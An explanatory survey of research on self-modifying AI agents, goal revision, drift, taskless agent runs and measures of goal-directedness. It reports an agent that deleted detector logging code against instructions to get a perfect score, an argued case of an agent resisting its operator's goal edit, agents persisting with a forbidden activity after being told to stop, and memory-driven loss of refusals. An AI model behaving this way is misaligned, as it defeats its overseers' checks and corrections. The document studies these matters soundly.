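The condition in step 4 keeps agents that lose the ability to edit code out of the archive, so every archived agent can continue to modify itself. This entry rule is enough to explain the pattern, though an observer might see it as a drive to self-improve.

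The system came closest to changing what counted as success in a separate experiment, which tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't run. The researchers used special markers in the logs to detect real tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them. This defeated the detector, but the system was still selecting agents by their score.

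Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine use a fixed procedure to propose changes to themselves. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes this procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can also rewrite itself. If the library agent worked this way, its task agent would repair date functions, and its meta agent might respond to a failed repair by adding a test for daylight saving time. The meta agent could also change its own method, for example by recording which earlier changes had helped.

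Being able to improve the meta agent directly should matter most outside programming, where it makes the method easier to apply. Getting better at fixing bugs will probably also make an agent better at editing its own code, but getting better at marking essays may not.

Hyperagents make much of U writable. In the earlier example of an agent that revised its aims for coherence, a meta agent could rewrite the fixed procedure for deciding which aim to drop. However, the system keeps its predecessor's archive and exploration method, so researchers still judge a new way of making changes by how well the resulting agents perform. In both systems, self-modification changes how the system pursues its objective but leaves the objective the same.

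Two related systems change the measure of success. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how promising its whole line of descendants is, a measure the researchers chose. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine lets evaluators evolve along with the agents. This is closer to objective revision because the standard for selecting agents can change during the run. Whether the system chose the new standard depends on what decides which evaluators survive. If the researchers wrote that rule, they still set the objective, though indirectly.

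The evidence for open-ended improvement is also limited. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, September 2026), a survey that is not peer-reviewed, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. Existing studies have not established that this improvement can continue without limit or reliably accelerate.

### Weights

Changing the weights could affect the system more deeply than changing the text or code around them, because the weights determine how the model interprets its instructions. How far this could change the objective depends on who scores the training data.

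In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024), a model writes new requests and several answers to each. It then scores each answer out of five, using criteria the researchers put in its prompt, such as relevance and usefulness. The program pairs the best and worst answers and trains the model to prefer the best. The new version of the model writes and scores in the next round.

This relies on the fact that judging text is often easier than writing it. But *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model's current ability to judge limits what it can gain.

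Because the same weights produce and grade the answers, each round of training also changes how the model grades. The written criteria stay the same, but the model's interpretation of "useful" may change. For example, if the model gives long answers slightly higher grades, training will make its answers longer and might strengthen that preference. After several rounds, the model could be applying a different standard from the one the researchers intended. This is a more direct route to a changed objective than anything in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the model needn't have a reason for the change.

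Zweiger and colleagues' own system, SEAL, lets the model write its training data but not mark it. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", for example a list of the passage's implications. The program then trains the model on the self-edit:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

Here SE is the self-edit, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which means training the model to reproduce example text. An outer loop then tests the updated model with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again. In the basic version, the reward is

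r = 1 if the update improved the model's performance on the test, and r = 0 otherwise

The program uses these rewards to train the model to write better self-edits. For the passages, it rewards only the self-edit that produces the largest improvement among several candidates.

After this training, SEAL's self-edits raised accuracy on the questions to 47.0%, compared with 33.5% for training on the passage itself. They also worked better than training data written by GPT-4.1, a larger model.

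In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. Its self-edits specified how to transform the examples, for instance by rotating them, and chose settings such as how fast to learn and how many times to go through the data. Zweiger and colleagues selected eight puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and tried five self-edits on each. After outer-loop training, 29 of the 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to the right answer, compared with 20% without that training. The model solved none of the puzzles when its weights didn't change. Settings chosen by people still did better than the model's self-edits.

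SEAL learns how to train itself, but its objective stays fixed even as its weights change, because the questions and correct answers come from the researchers' data. If the model also wrote the questions and the marking scheme, it could earn rewards by setting itself easy tests, and the designers would need another standard to prevent that.

### What a completely rewritable program could do

All of these systems still depend on something they can't rewrite. Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about what they call introspective self-improvement programs, which can rewrite all of their own code.

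In each round, the program reads its own source code e, simulates itself for up to T steps, evaluates the result and writes a successor:

e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

Here f_T is the simulator, V is the evaluator and M is the part that makes modifications. The construction uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that programs can work with their own source code. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own source code.

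The new theorem states that from any program of this kind, a finite series of modifications can lead to any source code at all. Every version before the last can still modify itself, and no part of the program is immune to change, including V and M. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The program can recover its complete source code exactly.
- It can compute where each part of the code begins and ends.
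- Each version writes a complete successor, which then runs.
- Simulation, evaluation and modification always finish, which is why T has to be finite.

The proof is less exciting than the result because it relies on exhaustive search. It uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible strings in order, storing each one in a spare part of the program. The modifier eventually reaches the target code, and a last step outputs it.

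Reading the theorem literally is also a problem, because V, M and the simulator are fixed calculations, so a program with a particular V and M has only one possible successor. For example, if M returns the code unchanged, the program stays the same forever. The theorem makes sense only as a claim about what such a program could become with a suitable V and M. Zhang and colleagues note that an evaluator restricts which path the system takes, though not which programs are reachable in principle.

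The theorem therefore can't supply a reason to change goals. If the library agent were a program of this kind, one series of edits would turn it into an agent that writes limericks, and another would turn it into an agent that spreads the library everywhere. The theorem guarantees that both series exist, but they have to be ranked using V. As in the regress argument, any judgement in favour of replacing V comes from the old V.

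When Zhang and colleagues choose V and M to match the Gödel machine, the program's utility depends on external rewards that it can't rewrite. So even their most complete form of self-modification serves a goal that someone else provides.

A second theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible successor, whether it meets a given standard of performance. An agent might therefore be unable to tell whether a new version of itself would serve its current goal. Testing the successor for a limited time helps, but it can't reveal later failures.

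Because the program can rewrite any safety rule in its source code, it can't guarantee that the rule will survive. A secure rule has to be enforced by something outside the program's reach, such as separate hardware or a person with a veto. This seems the most useful result for developers, who could keep the evaluator out of the program's reach as well.

Current language model agents don't satisfy the first assumption. Their weights are far too large to fit in the context window, and no established evidence shows that deployed models can read and control their own weights. Gödel Agent, a system that rewrites its own code while running, doesn't rewrite the model that the code calls. The theorem therefore describes an ideal program, and its relevance to language models is still an open question.

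### Would an agent want to change its goals?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that an agent able to rewrite its goals would usually try to preserve them, because it would judge any change by the goals it already has. If it adopted different goals, it would stop working towards its current ones, so it would normally see the change as a mistake.

Suppose the library agent wants its users to have a stable library, and someone proposes an edit to its SOUL.md that makes new features its only goal. The agent would expect its future self to break things, so it would reject the edit. The agent might also try to stop its operator from applying it.

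Omohundro allowed for exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals to make a threat believable, if opponents could see that it now wanted to carry the threat out. But it would change them because the threat served its old goals.

Seth Herd is less confident that goals will stay the same. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, he argues that developers will add memory because it makes agents more useful, and that the uncertainty is mostly about how soon. Agents that learn from experience may then acquire beliefs that change what their goals mean in practice, such as "LLM agents are a type of person". Herd also worries that a model that remembers and reflects could reason its way to new goals.

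Suppose the library agent's instruction is to help the people who use the library. Over several months, it records that most bug reports come from other AI agents, and it concludes that these agents are people too. It then redesigns the library for them and stops writing documentation that humans can follow. The instruction now has a very different effect, although nobody has edited it.

Omohundro's argument doesn't rule this out, because the agent treats the change as learning who its users are, not as giving up its goal. The argument works best for an agent that has a precise goal and can predict the effects of changing it. A language model agent's goals come from instructions in ordinary language and from tendencies left by training. These may be vague or conflict with each other, which leaves a lot of room for reinterpretation.

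But Herd's route still needs a standard for judging whether a goal is new. The agent started helping other AI agents because it already wanted to help people, so it is pursuing a wider version of the goal it was given. This may still be a large and dangerous change. There would be stronger evidence of a new goal if the agent kept helping other AI agents after learning that its instruction covered only humans.

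Both arguments could be right about the same agent. It might reject an obvious attempt to replace its goal, yet gradually accept a new interpretation of the goal that leads to the same behaviour. Herd thinks preventing learning that changes alignment would be desirable but difficult. He suggests that researchers can study the effects now, without waiting for more capable agents.

### Does drift count as revision?

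An agent can also change without reasoning about its goals at all. *Layered Mutability* (2026) tested whether restoring an agent's original self-description would undo such a change. The original description told the model, gpt-4.1-mini, to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. An edited version told it to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. The experiment compared four conditions:

- the original description with no memory
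- the edited description with no memory
- the edited description with memories built up over repeated interactions
- the original description, restored after those interactions, with the memories kept

Another model, gpt-4.1, scored the answers. After the original description was restored, the answers still showed more of the decisive style than at baseline and matched the current description much less well. Someone who read only the self-description would have wrongly concluded that the agent was back to normal.

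*Correction: the clause above that begins "After the original description was back in place" concerns the fourth condition, in which the agent kept its memories.*

This is good evidence that memory can preserve a change after the text that caused it is gone. It's weaker evidence about goals, because the experiment was small, measured the style of the answers and began with an edit by the experimenter. The agent may just have been copying the style of the answers in its memory.

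Safety behaviour can drift too. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues (2025) found that a coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after accumulating memories of its own work. Agents can also drift within one long task, so studies of self-modification need a comparison agent that does the same work but can't change itself.

Drift like this counts as objective revision only if the agent's standard has changed, not just its behaviour. Suppose the library agent gradually starts approving riskier patches. If it would still choose the safer of two patches when shown both side by side without labels, its standard is the same and it has become worse at following it, perhaps because it is copying the quick approvals in its notes. If it now consistently prefers the riskier patch in that comparison, its standard for success has changed, which is objective revision even if nobody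 intended it.

That still wouldn't make the new objective self-directed, because the change may have happened without any reflection, as with Isabella's interest in literature. But a goal that starts by accident could later become the agent's own.

By Omohundro's argument, an agent that cares about a goal should try to correct its own drift away from it. To test whether the library agent has such a goal, researchers could show it how its approvals have changed and let it choose whether to restore its earlier standard, making it give up something useful either way. If it gave that up to restore the earlier standard, that would suggest it still had the old goal. If it repeatedly did so to keep the new standard, the drift might have given it a new goal. But if its choice depended mainly on how the researchers worded the question, it would probably not be committed to either.

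## Running an agent without a task

Sophia's agent had six idle hours, but it also had an identity goal and a creed to guide what it did in that time. A more direct way to look for an agent's own goals is to give it no task. The researcher keeps the agent loop and its memory, feeds the agent's output back as its next input, and records which activities it takes up.

When an agent runs without a task, no user has asked for the projects it starts, but a project could still have come from the agent's standing instructions, its training, whoever it talks to, or its own earlier notes. Only a project that grew out of its own notes would support the idea that a feedback loop can give a system new goals.

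### Eighteen runs with nothing to do

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six models without a task. In each cycle, the agent reasoned, used its tools and finished by writing a reflection and a plan. The program immediately restarted it with that text as input. The agent's only tools let it use a memory that lasted across cycles and send messages to a human operator, who answered but didn't normally start a conversation. It couldn't run code or change anything outside its own memory.

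Each model did three runs of ten cycles each. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In 7 runs the agent built projects, in 4 it ran experiments on itself, and in 7 it wrote philosophical descriptions of its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Self-experiments | Philosophy | Temperature | Messages to operator per run | Rating of own experience (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
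| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.15 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 5.3 |

The projects could be elaborate. One o3 agent used its existing knowledge of ant colonies to design a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a warning scent. It then wrote code to test the algorithm and found four bugs by reasoning through the code without running it.

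A Gemini run shows how a self-experiment could develop. The agent first asked the operator about its purpose. The operator replied that the aim was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom" to follow its interests, and the agent chose emergence as its first topic. It asked for examples, which the operator supplied, and compared its own case to consciousness arising from neurons. By the seventh cycle, it had combined its notes on purpose, curiosity, emergence and environment into a self-model and was asking whether it could predict its own behaviour.

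The agent predicted that it would start cycle 9 by sending the operator a message about predictability in complex systems, but it started by reading its self-model. It called this an "exciting discovery" and said it had felt a pull to return to its "core identity" before acting. For the next test, it predicted only that it would start with some kind of internal reflection, and it counted any use of its memory as reflection. This was a much safer prediction, since reading its notes is the obvious first step for an agent that has just restarted. The run resembles an experiment, but it had only one trial, and the agent gave its explanation after seeing the result.

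None of the 18 agents asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or its interrupted existence, or tried to keep running after the session. The lack of attempts to keep running means little, because they had no tool that could have done it. The lack of requests is more informative, because they could easily have asked the operator.

Szeider also had every model rate all 18 runs for signs of experience, from 1 for none to 10 for something as rich as a mature human's. When a model rated another's run, the program swapped it in after the tenth cycle, so it read the other model's history as its own. The 108 ratings depended heavily on which model gave them. GPT-5 gave Grok's runs an average of 1.0, while Gemini gave the same runs 6.3. Grok rated its own runs 1.0 but Claude Sonnet's 9.3, though it read both as its own history. The correlation between raters was only 0.23, so the ratings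 can't be used to determine which agents had experiences.

### What 14 out of 18 is worth

The table shows roughly how much an agent's activity depended on its model. If we guess that each run follows its model's most common pattern, we are right for 3 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 14 of the 18 runs. If we guess the same pattern for every run, either projects or philosophy, we are right for only 7. Every run used the same prompt and program, so the differences in activity most likely come from the models. Szeider attributes the patterns to training, not self-awareness.

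The agents also settled on their activities early. The o3 agent set its objective within the first two cycles. One Opus agent was writing about the paradox of its "first moment of consciousness" in cycle 1, when there was no earlier reflection to feed back. The loop is therefore very unlikely to have supplied these agents' themes, though it gave the agents room to develop them.

However, the figure of 14 looks better than it is, because the guesses were made after seeing the answers.

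With three runs per model and three patterns, a model's most common pattern always fits at least one run. If the 18 labels were assigned to the models at random, about 11 runs would fit on average, so 11 is a fairer comparison than 7. Random assignment would produce 14 or more fits about 4% of the time.

A stricter method is to predict each run from the same model's other two runs. With ties broken at random, this correctly predicts all nine runs from GPT-5, o3 and Opus, but only about two of the nine from the other models. So there is some evidence that GPT-5, o3 and Opus each have a settled tendency under this prompt, and very little evidence about the rest.

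Three runs of one model may also be less than three independent pieces of evidence. Szeider kept temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks among likely continuations, between 0 and 0.2. At 0, the model almost always picks the most likely continuation, so runs with the same prompt tend to begin alike. GPT-5's three project runs could therefore be close to one run repeated. But low temperature doesn't guarantee similar runs, since Grok also ran at 0 and produced a different pattern each time.

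Sorting the runs into categories also takes judgement. One Grok agent spent its run engineering emotions as memory functions. Szeider classes this as a project but notes its philosophical undertones. Counting it as philosophy instead would raise the number of runs that fit from 14 to 15.

### The prompt and the operator

The agents did have a broad task, much like Voyager's instruction to make diverse discoveries. According to the system prompt, each agent is "designed for continuous exploration" and "must proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that did nothing would be disobeying the prompt.

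The prompt also tells the agent that it exists in cycles, keeps memories and writes private notes to itself. The agent has no documents to read and nothing outside its memory to work on, so its own unusual situation is one of the few subjects it has. Philosophizing about its own nature may simply be a reasonable response to that prompt.

The operator's replies also gave the agents material. The Gemini agent took up emergence after the operator wrote about what "emerges". In one Opus run, the agent drew a connection with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof. After the operator challenged this connection, the agent turned to scientific theories of consciousness instead. Near the end of the run, the operator said their exchange was not an infinite game "since I'm mortal". The agent concluded that finitude creates meaning, which Szeider presents as the run's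 most significant insight.

The three models that never built a project sent the operator between 5.3 and 8.3 messages per run, while the other three sent 2.3 or fewer. Talking to a person may have drawn agents towards questions about themselves, or agents that wrote about themselves may have had more to ask. These runs can't separate the two explanations, but a few changes to the procedure could:

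- **Neutral wording.** The prompt would leave out exploration, cycles and private notes, and researchers would try several versions. If Opus still turned to philosophy, the original wording wouldn't be the reason.
- **No operator.** Messages would get no answer, or the same fixed answer every time.
- **No memory.** Every cycle would start from the prompt alone. If the agent kept choosing the same kind of activity, its memory and reflections would have contributed little to the choice.
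- **Longer runs.** Ten cycles show what an agent starts, but not whether it comes back to it.

Longer runs may be disappointing. Changkun, a blogger, let a team of agents work on software for a week, with a "Strategist" setting new goals after every round. The changes became more and more trivial, until the agents were renaming variables and adjusting log formats. This is an informal report on one system, but it suggests that a loop can keep producing goals long after the new ones stop being useful.

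### An agent that writes its own to-do list

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent from a small model, Qwen3-4B. The agent could read and write files, including its own source code, and run programs. In each run it proposed a task, solved it and stored a summary in a file that later runs could read. The system prompt encouraged it to be curious.

Without a task, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs to test for prime, perfect or square numbers. These are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues conclude that the model's choices followed patterns in its training data. The agent explored the files around it only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones.

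The agent also repeated tasks, which could look like persistence. It usually did this because it had not recorded that a task was done, or had recorded the result without the task. Its choices were most varied when it stored the task, the action and the outcome together. So when an agent returns to the same activity, researchers should first check whether its memory shows that it has already finished.

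Feedback from a user changed the agent's next task, but the agent didn't save the feedback, so the effect soon disappeared. The feedback-loop hypothesis instead requires experience to have a lasting effect on what the agent pursues. The study is qualitative and uses one small model. Nachkov and colleagues think training could teach agents to manage their memory and choose better tasks.

### Claude talking to Claude

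Another way to remove the task is to connect two copies of a model and let them talk. Anthropic did this when testing Claude Opus 4 and reported the results in the model's system card. The conversations opened with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of them, the two copies quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations analysed, about 96 times in each on average.

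Anthropic says that it did not train the model to do this, and calls the result a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. A system can reach an attractor without having it as a goal, just as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage, which is evidence against the idea that they were aiming for it. However, Claude also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave it a task or role. In one of these, it started by planning a criminal network and ended with lines of Buddhist poetry. A goal of the model's own could have displaced the task, but so could a long conversation in which each message amplified the tone of the one before. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could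 make the state harder to reach, for example by deducting task points for spiritual talk, and see whether the agents still worked their way towards it.

Later Claude models tend to talk about different things. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 200 conversations for each of seven models. Consciousness was the most common topic for both Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%). The Opus 4 figure is much lower than in the earlier card, perhaps because the newer analysis assigns each conversation one main topic. The most common topic for Opus 4.6 was whether the models were just performing, and for Mythos Preview it was uncertainty.

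The endings changed as well. About 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations ended in bliss, but this ending disappeared from version 4.5 onwards. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 conversations mostly ended with exchanges of single emojis. In 55% of its conversations, Mythos Preview repeatedly discussed why it couldn't end the conversation, which it couldn't do because the experiment runs for a fixed 30 turns.

These results support Szeider's main finding with far more runs per model. The preferred topics and endings changed from one version to the next while the procedure stayed much the same, so these preferences probably come from training, even though Anthropic didn't intend the bliss. The results are weaker evidence about feedback loops with memory, because each conversation started afresh.

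### Free weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village gives agents far more freedom to act. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each agent has its own computer, full internet access and a place in a shared group chat. The organisers usually assign a goal, but occasionally they let the agents choose their own. Most published accounts of the weeks when agents chose are summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the site warns that these summaries may contain mistakes.

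AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes a week in October 2025 when the agents chose varied goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made computer art, o3 tried to build a bot that fetched NASA's picture of the day, and GPT-5 archived AI research papers. But the organiser had suggested that they not all pick the same goal and asked them not to create documents or spreadsheets, and later reminded them to stop waiting around. Despite the request about documents, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a framework for AI ethics and a retrospective on the Village.

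In February 2026, the organiser's opening message encouraged the agents to pick something new, urged them not to sleep or wait, and mentioned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the longest-serving agent, would retire that week. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that the agents then built a time capsule, an operations handbook and a timeline of the Village's history, and that eight of them worked together to preserve what Claude 3.7 Sonnet had learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dozens of essays about how agents coordinate. The retirement notice probably prompted some of this work. But these agents had the whole internet available and still spent much of the week writing about themselves, so Szeider's restricted tools may not be the only reason his agents did the same.

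The best candidate for a goal of the agents' own is documenting "platform bugs" that were probably their own mistakes. They spent most of a free week in August 2025 doing this, according to AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*. The next week they had to hold debates, but AI Digest reports that they abandoned debating to document more bugs, although the organiser repeatedly told them to stop. In October he asked them to avoid the subject. When they could choose again in December, they went back to documenting bugs until someone reminded them that most of the problems were user error (AI Digest, 2025).

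The agents pursued this activity in place of an assigned goal, continued after being told to stop, and returned to it after interruptions. These are signs that a goal has become an agent's own. A simpler explanation is that the agents kept clicking the wrong things, and that models trained in software work tend to report a fault whenever something unexpected happens. Each new error would then trigger the habit again, without any lasting goal. Moving the agents to an environment where their tools worked smoothly would help distinguish between these explanations. If they still went looking for bugs, and neglected other work to do so, habit would be a less convincing explanation.

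The Village can't settle this by itself, because the agents share a chat, where one agent's complaint can prompt others to complain, and the organisers add and remove models and change the instructions as they go. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* acknowledges that the Village isn't a lab experiment that can isolate differences.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents where MJ Rathbun had spent time, opened in January 2026. Within days, its posts included the founding of a religion called Crustafarianism, declarations that humanity was obsolete and claims to have invented a secret language. Many observers took this as a sign that machines were developing their own aims.

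Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out how much of this came from people. Agents running on OpenClaw wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and perhaps post. Li reasoned that an owner who tells an agent to post will break this rhythm, and measured the irregularity of each agent's posts with the coefficient of variation,

CoV = σ / μ

where μ is the average gap between posts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a CoV of about 0.18. One with gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of about 1.44. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

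Li then looked for the earliest posts on six themes that had attracted attention, and none came from an agent with clearly regular timing. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion came from agents with irregular timing. Agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today". The first anti-human post came from an agent whose timing was in the middle range, with a CoV of 0.88. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after a security breach took the site offline and owners had to log their agents in again.

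The percentages are less reliable than they look. An agent might post irregularly because its computer was off or because it found little worth answering, and an owner could dictate every word of a post that went out on schedule. Li found no significant link between timing and either the content of posts or the characteristics of the owners' accounts, so the main check on the method was the shutdown. But the paper gives two incompatible accounts of what happened after it. In one, human-influenced agents returned first, and irregular posters made up 87.7% of the authors in the first six hours. In the other, regular agents resumed before the human operators did because they needed no manual reconfiguration, although the paper also reports that every agent had to log in again.

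Evidence besides timing also points to human involvement. Li cites security researchers at Wiz, who found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, and a 404 Media investigation, which found that people could post as any agent. Four accounts, apparently running automated scripts, wrote about 32% of all comments in the first part of the study, almost all of them on a single day. The agents also had few sustained exchanges in which they could have developed a shared purpose. Nearly 94% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment, and when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time.

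Even a perfectly regular agent may be carrying out its owner's wishes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that the human behind a Moltbook agent determines what it believes and which topics it takes up, through files such as SOUL.md, although some owners leave more latitude than others. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes earlier findings that agents' behaviour depends mainly on SOUL.md and responds little to social feedback. If that is right, an owner could change an agent more with one edit to the file than other agents could with weeks of replies, and an unprompted post could still be following an instruction the owner wrote long before.

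## Testing whether a declared goal controls behaviour

Suppose that after several months the library agent writes in its notes, "I want this library to keep working on old computers." Its instructions don't mention old computers. The note is a hypothesis about what the agent will do. One patch that helps old computers is weak evidence for that hypothesis, because something other than the stated goal could explain the patch.

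Sometimes an agent's situation is enough to prompt an action that an observer might take as evidence of a goal, even when the agent has no task description. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent holding a book beside a shelf. Putting the book on the shelf is the obvious next move, although the task might have been to put it on the desk. When the researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx" and let models either ask questions or pick a concrete action, the models generally picked an action more often when the context suggested one.

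Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the second explanation looks more likely. They recommend testing models the same way, by changing one feature of the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes as it would if the model had that goal.

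For the library agent, four changes would be informative:

- The old computer it uses for testing goes offline. An agent with the goal should look for another way to test, such as software that imitates the machine.
- Helping old computers starts to cost something, such as points on the developer's score.
- Other interesting work turns up. The agent should come back to old computers afterwards.
- An outside check confirms that the library now runs on all of them. The agent should stop.

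Agents can stop pursuing a goal too early or stick with it too long. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested whether agents keep going until an outside program has confirmed a required number of valid items. Frontier agents completed many tasks that called for 50 items, but did much worse at 100. In the fishing-net game that Molinaro and colleagues adapted, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as prone as people to stay with a catch after it had stopped being the best choice.

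### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this kind of reasoning in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

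The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which gives every outcome a score. Since an agent could pursue U well or badly, MacDermott and colleagues compare it with a whole family of imaginary agents. Each one reaches a certain average score and is otherwise as random as possible, so the comparison assumes nothing about the agent except the goal. For a single decision, an imaginary agent chooses action a in situation s with probability

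π_β(a | s) = exp(β·U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β·U(a′, s))

where U(a, s) is the expected utility of the action and the sum covers every available action a′. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the agent picks the best action more and more reliably. If π is the real agent's behaviour and n is the number of available actions, then

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

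E_π is the average over what the real agent does, and max_β means that we use the β that best predicts the agent's behaviour. For a series of decisions, the formula adds one term per decision, and the imaginary agents also take later consequences into account.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or its right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, and the mouse goes the right way 80% of the time. The best prediction comes from β = ln 2, because exp(β) is then 2, exp(−β) is 0.5, and 2/2.5 = 0.8. The calculation is

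- average log probability with the goal: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50
- average log probability for random choice: ln(1/2) = −0.69
- MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese has a maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of 0.69, the highest possible score with two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. An agent that can't affect the outcome also scores 0. For example, Sophia's agent could not change its imaginary user's stress, so its MEG towards reducing that stress would be 0, no matter how caring its self-written rewards sounded.

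If the library agent chose the patch that suits old computers in 80% of two-way choices, it would also score 0.19 per choice, or about 1.93 on average over ten independent choices. A typical set of ten would then be about seven times (e^1.93) as probable for an agent with the goal as for one choosing at random.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though. If the patches that suit old computers also happen to be the shortest, an agent that habitually chose short patches would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious goal can predict behaviour well in some situations and fail in others, and suggest that interventions might expose it. To test for this, the researchers would need to offer the library agent some long patches that help old computers and some short ones that don't.

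Vague goals also produce little evidence. In a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area from one square to four. The best possible policy then scored lower for goal-directedness, because a bigger target is easier to reach. Nearly any competent patch "helps users", so declaring that goal predicts very little about what an agent will do. A goal can also be defined as the agent's own actions, and an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation can then get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. A declared goal is part of that text, so the measurement has to use something outside it, such as whether the library runs on an old computer.

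The method can also search through many utility functions and take the highest score, which could help when an agent describes its goal wrongly. But it requires running various policies in the agent's environment, and the calculation may be impractical for large environments.

### How much of their ability models use

If an agent makes little progress towards a goal, it may not be trying, or it may not be able to do any better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve:

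GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of random choice, and R_c is the best result possible with the model's abilities. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, GD is 2/3. Even a weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

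To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. In the tower task, a model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors in that test to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the main task.

Most of the eight models tested did not fully use their abilities, even with five blocks or fewer. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. They did very well on a task in which the environment replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes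 inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia, so distraction was less of a problem for them than taking too few measurements.

Everitt and colleagues also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The first message improved its results and the second made them worse, but even the encouraged model fell well short of what it could do. In another test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway up, and models could rebuild it or give up. Except among the Gemini models, willingness to rebuild roughly matched GD scores, which suggests that GD measures something more general than care in measuring.

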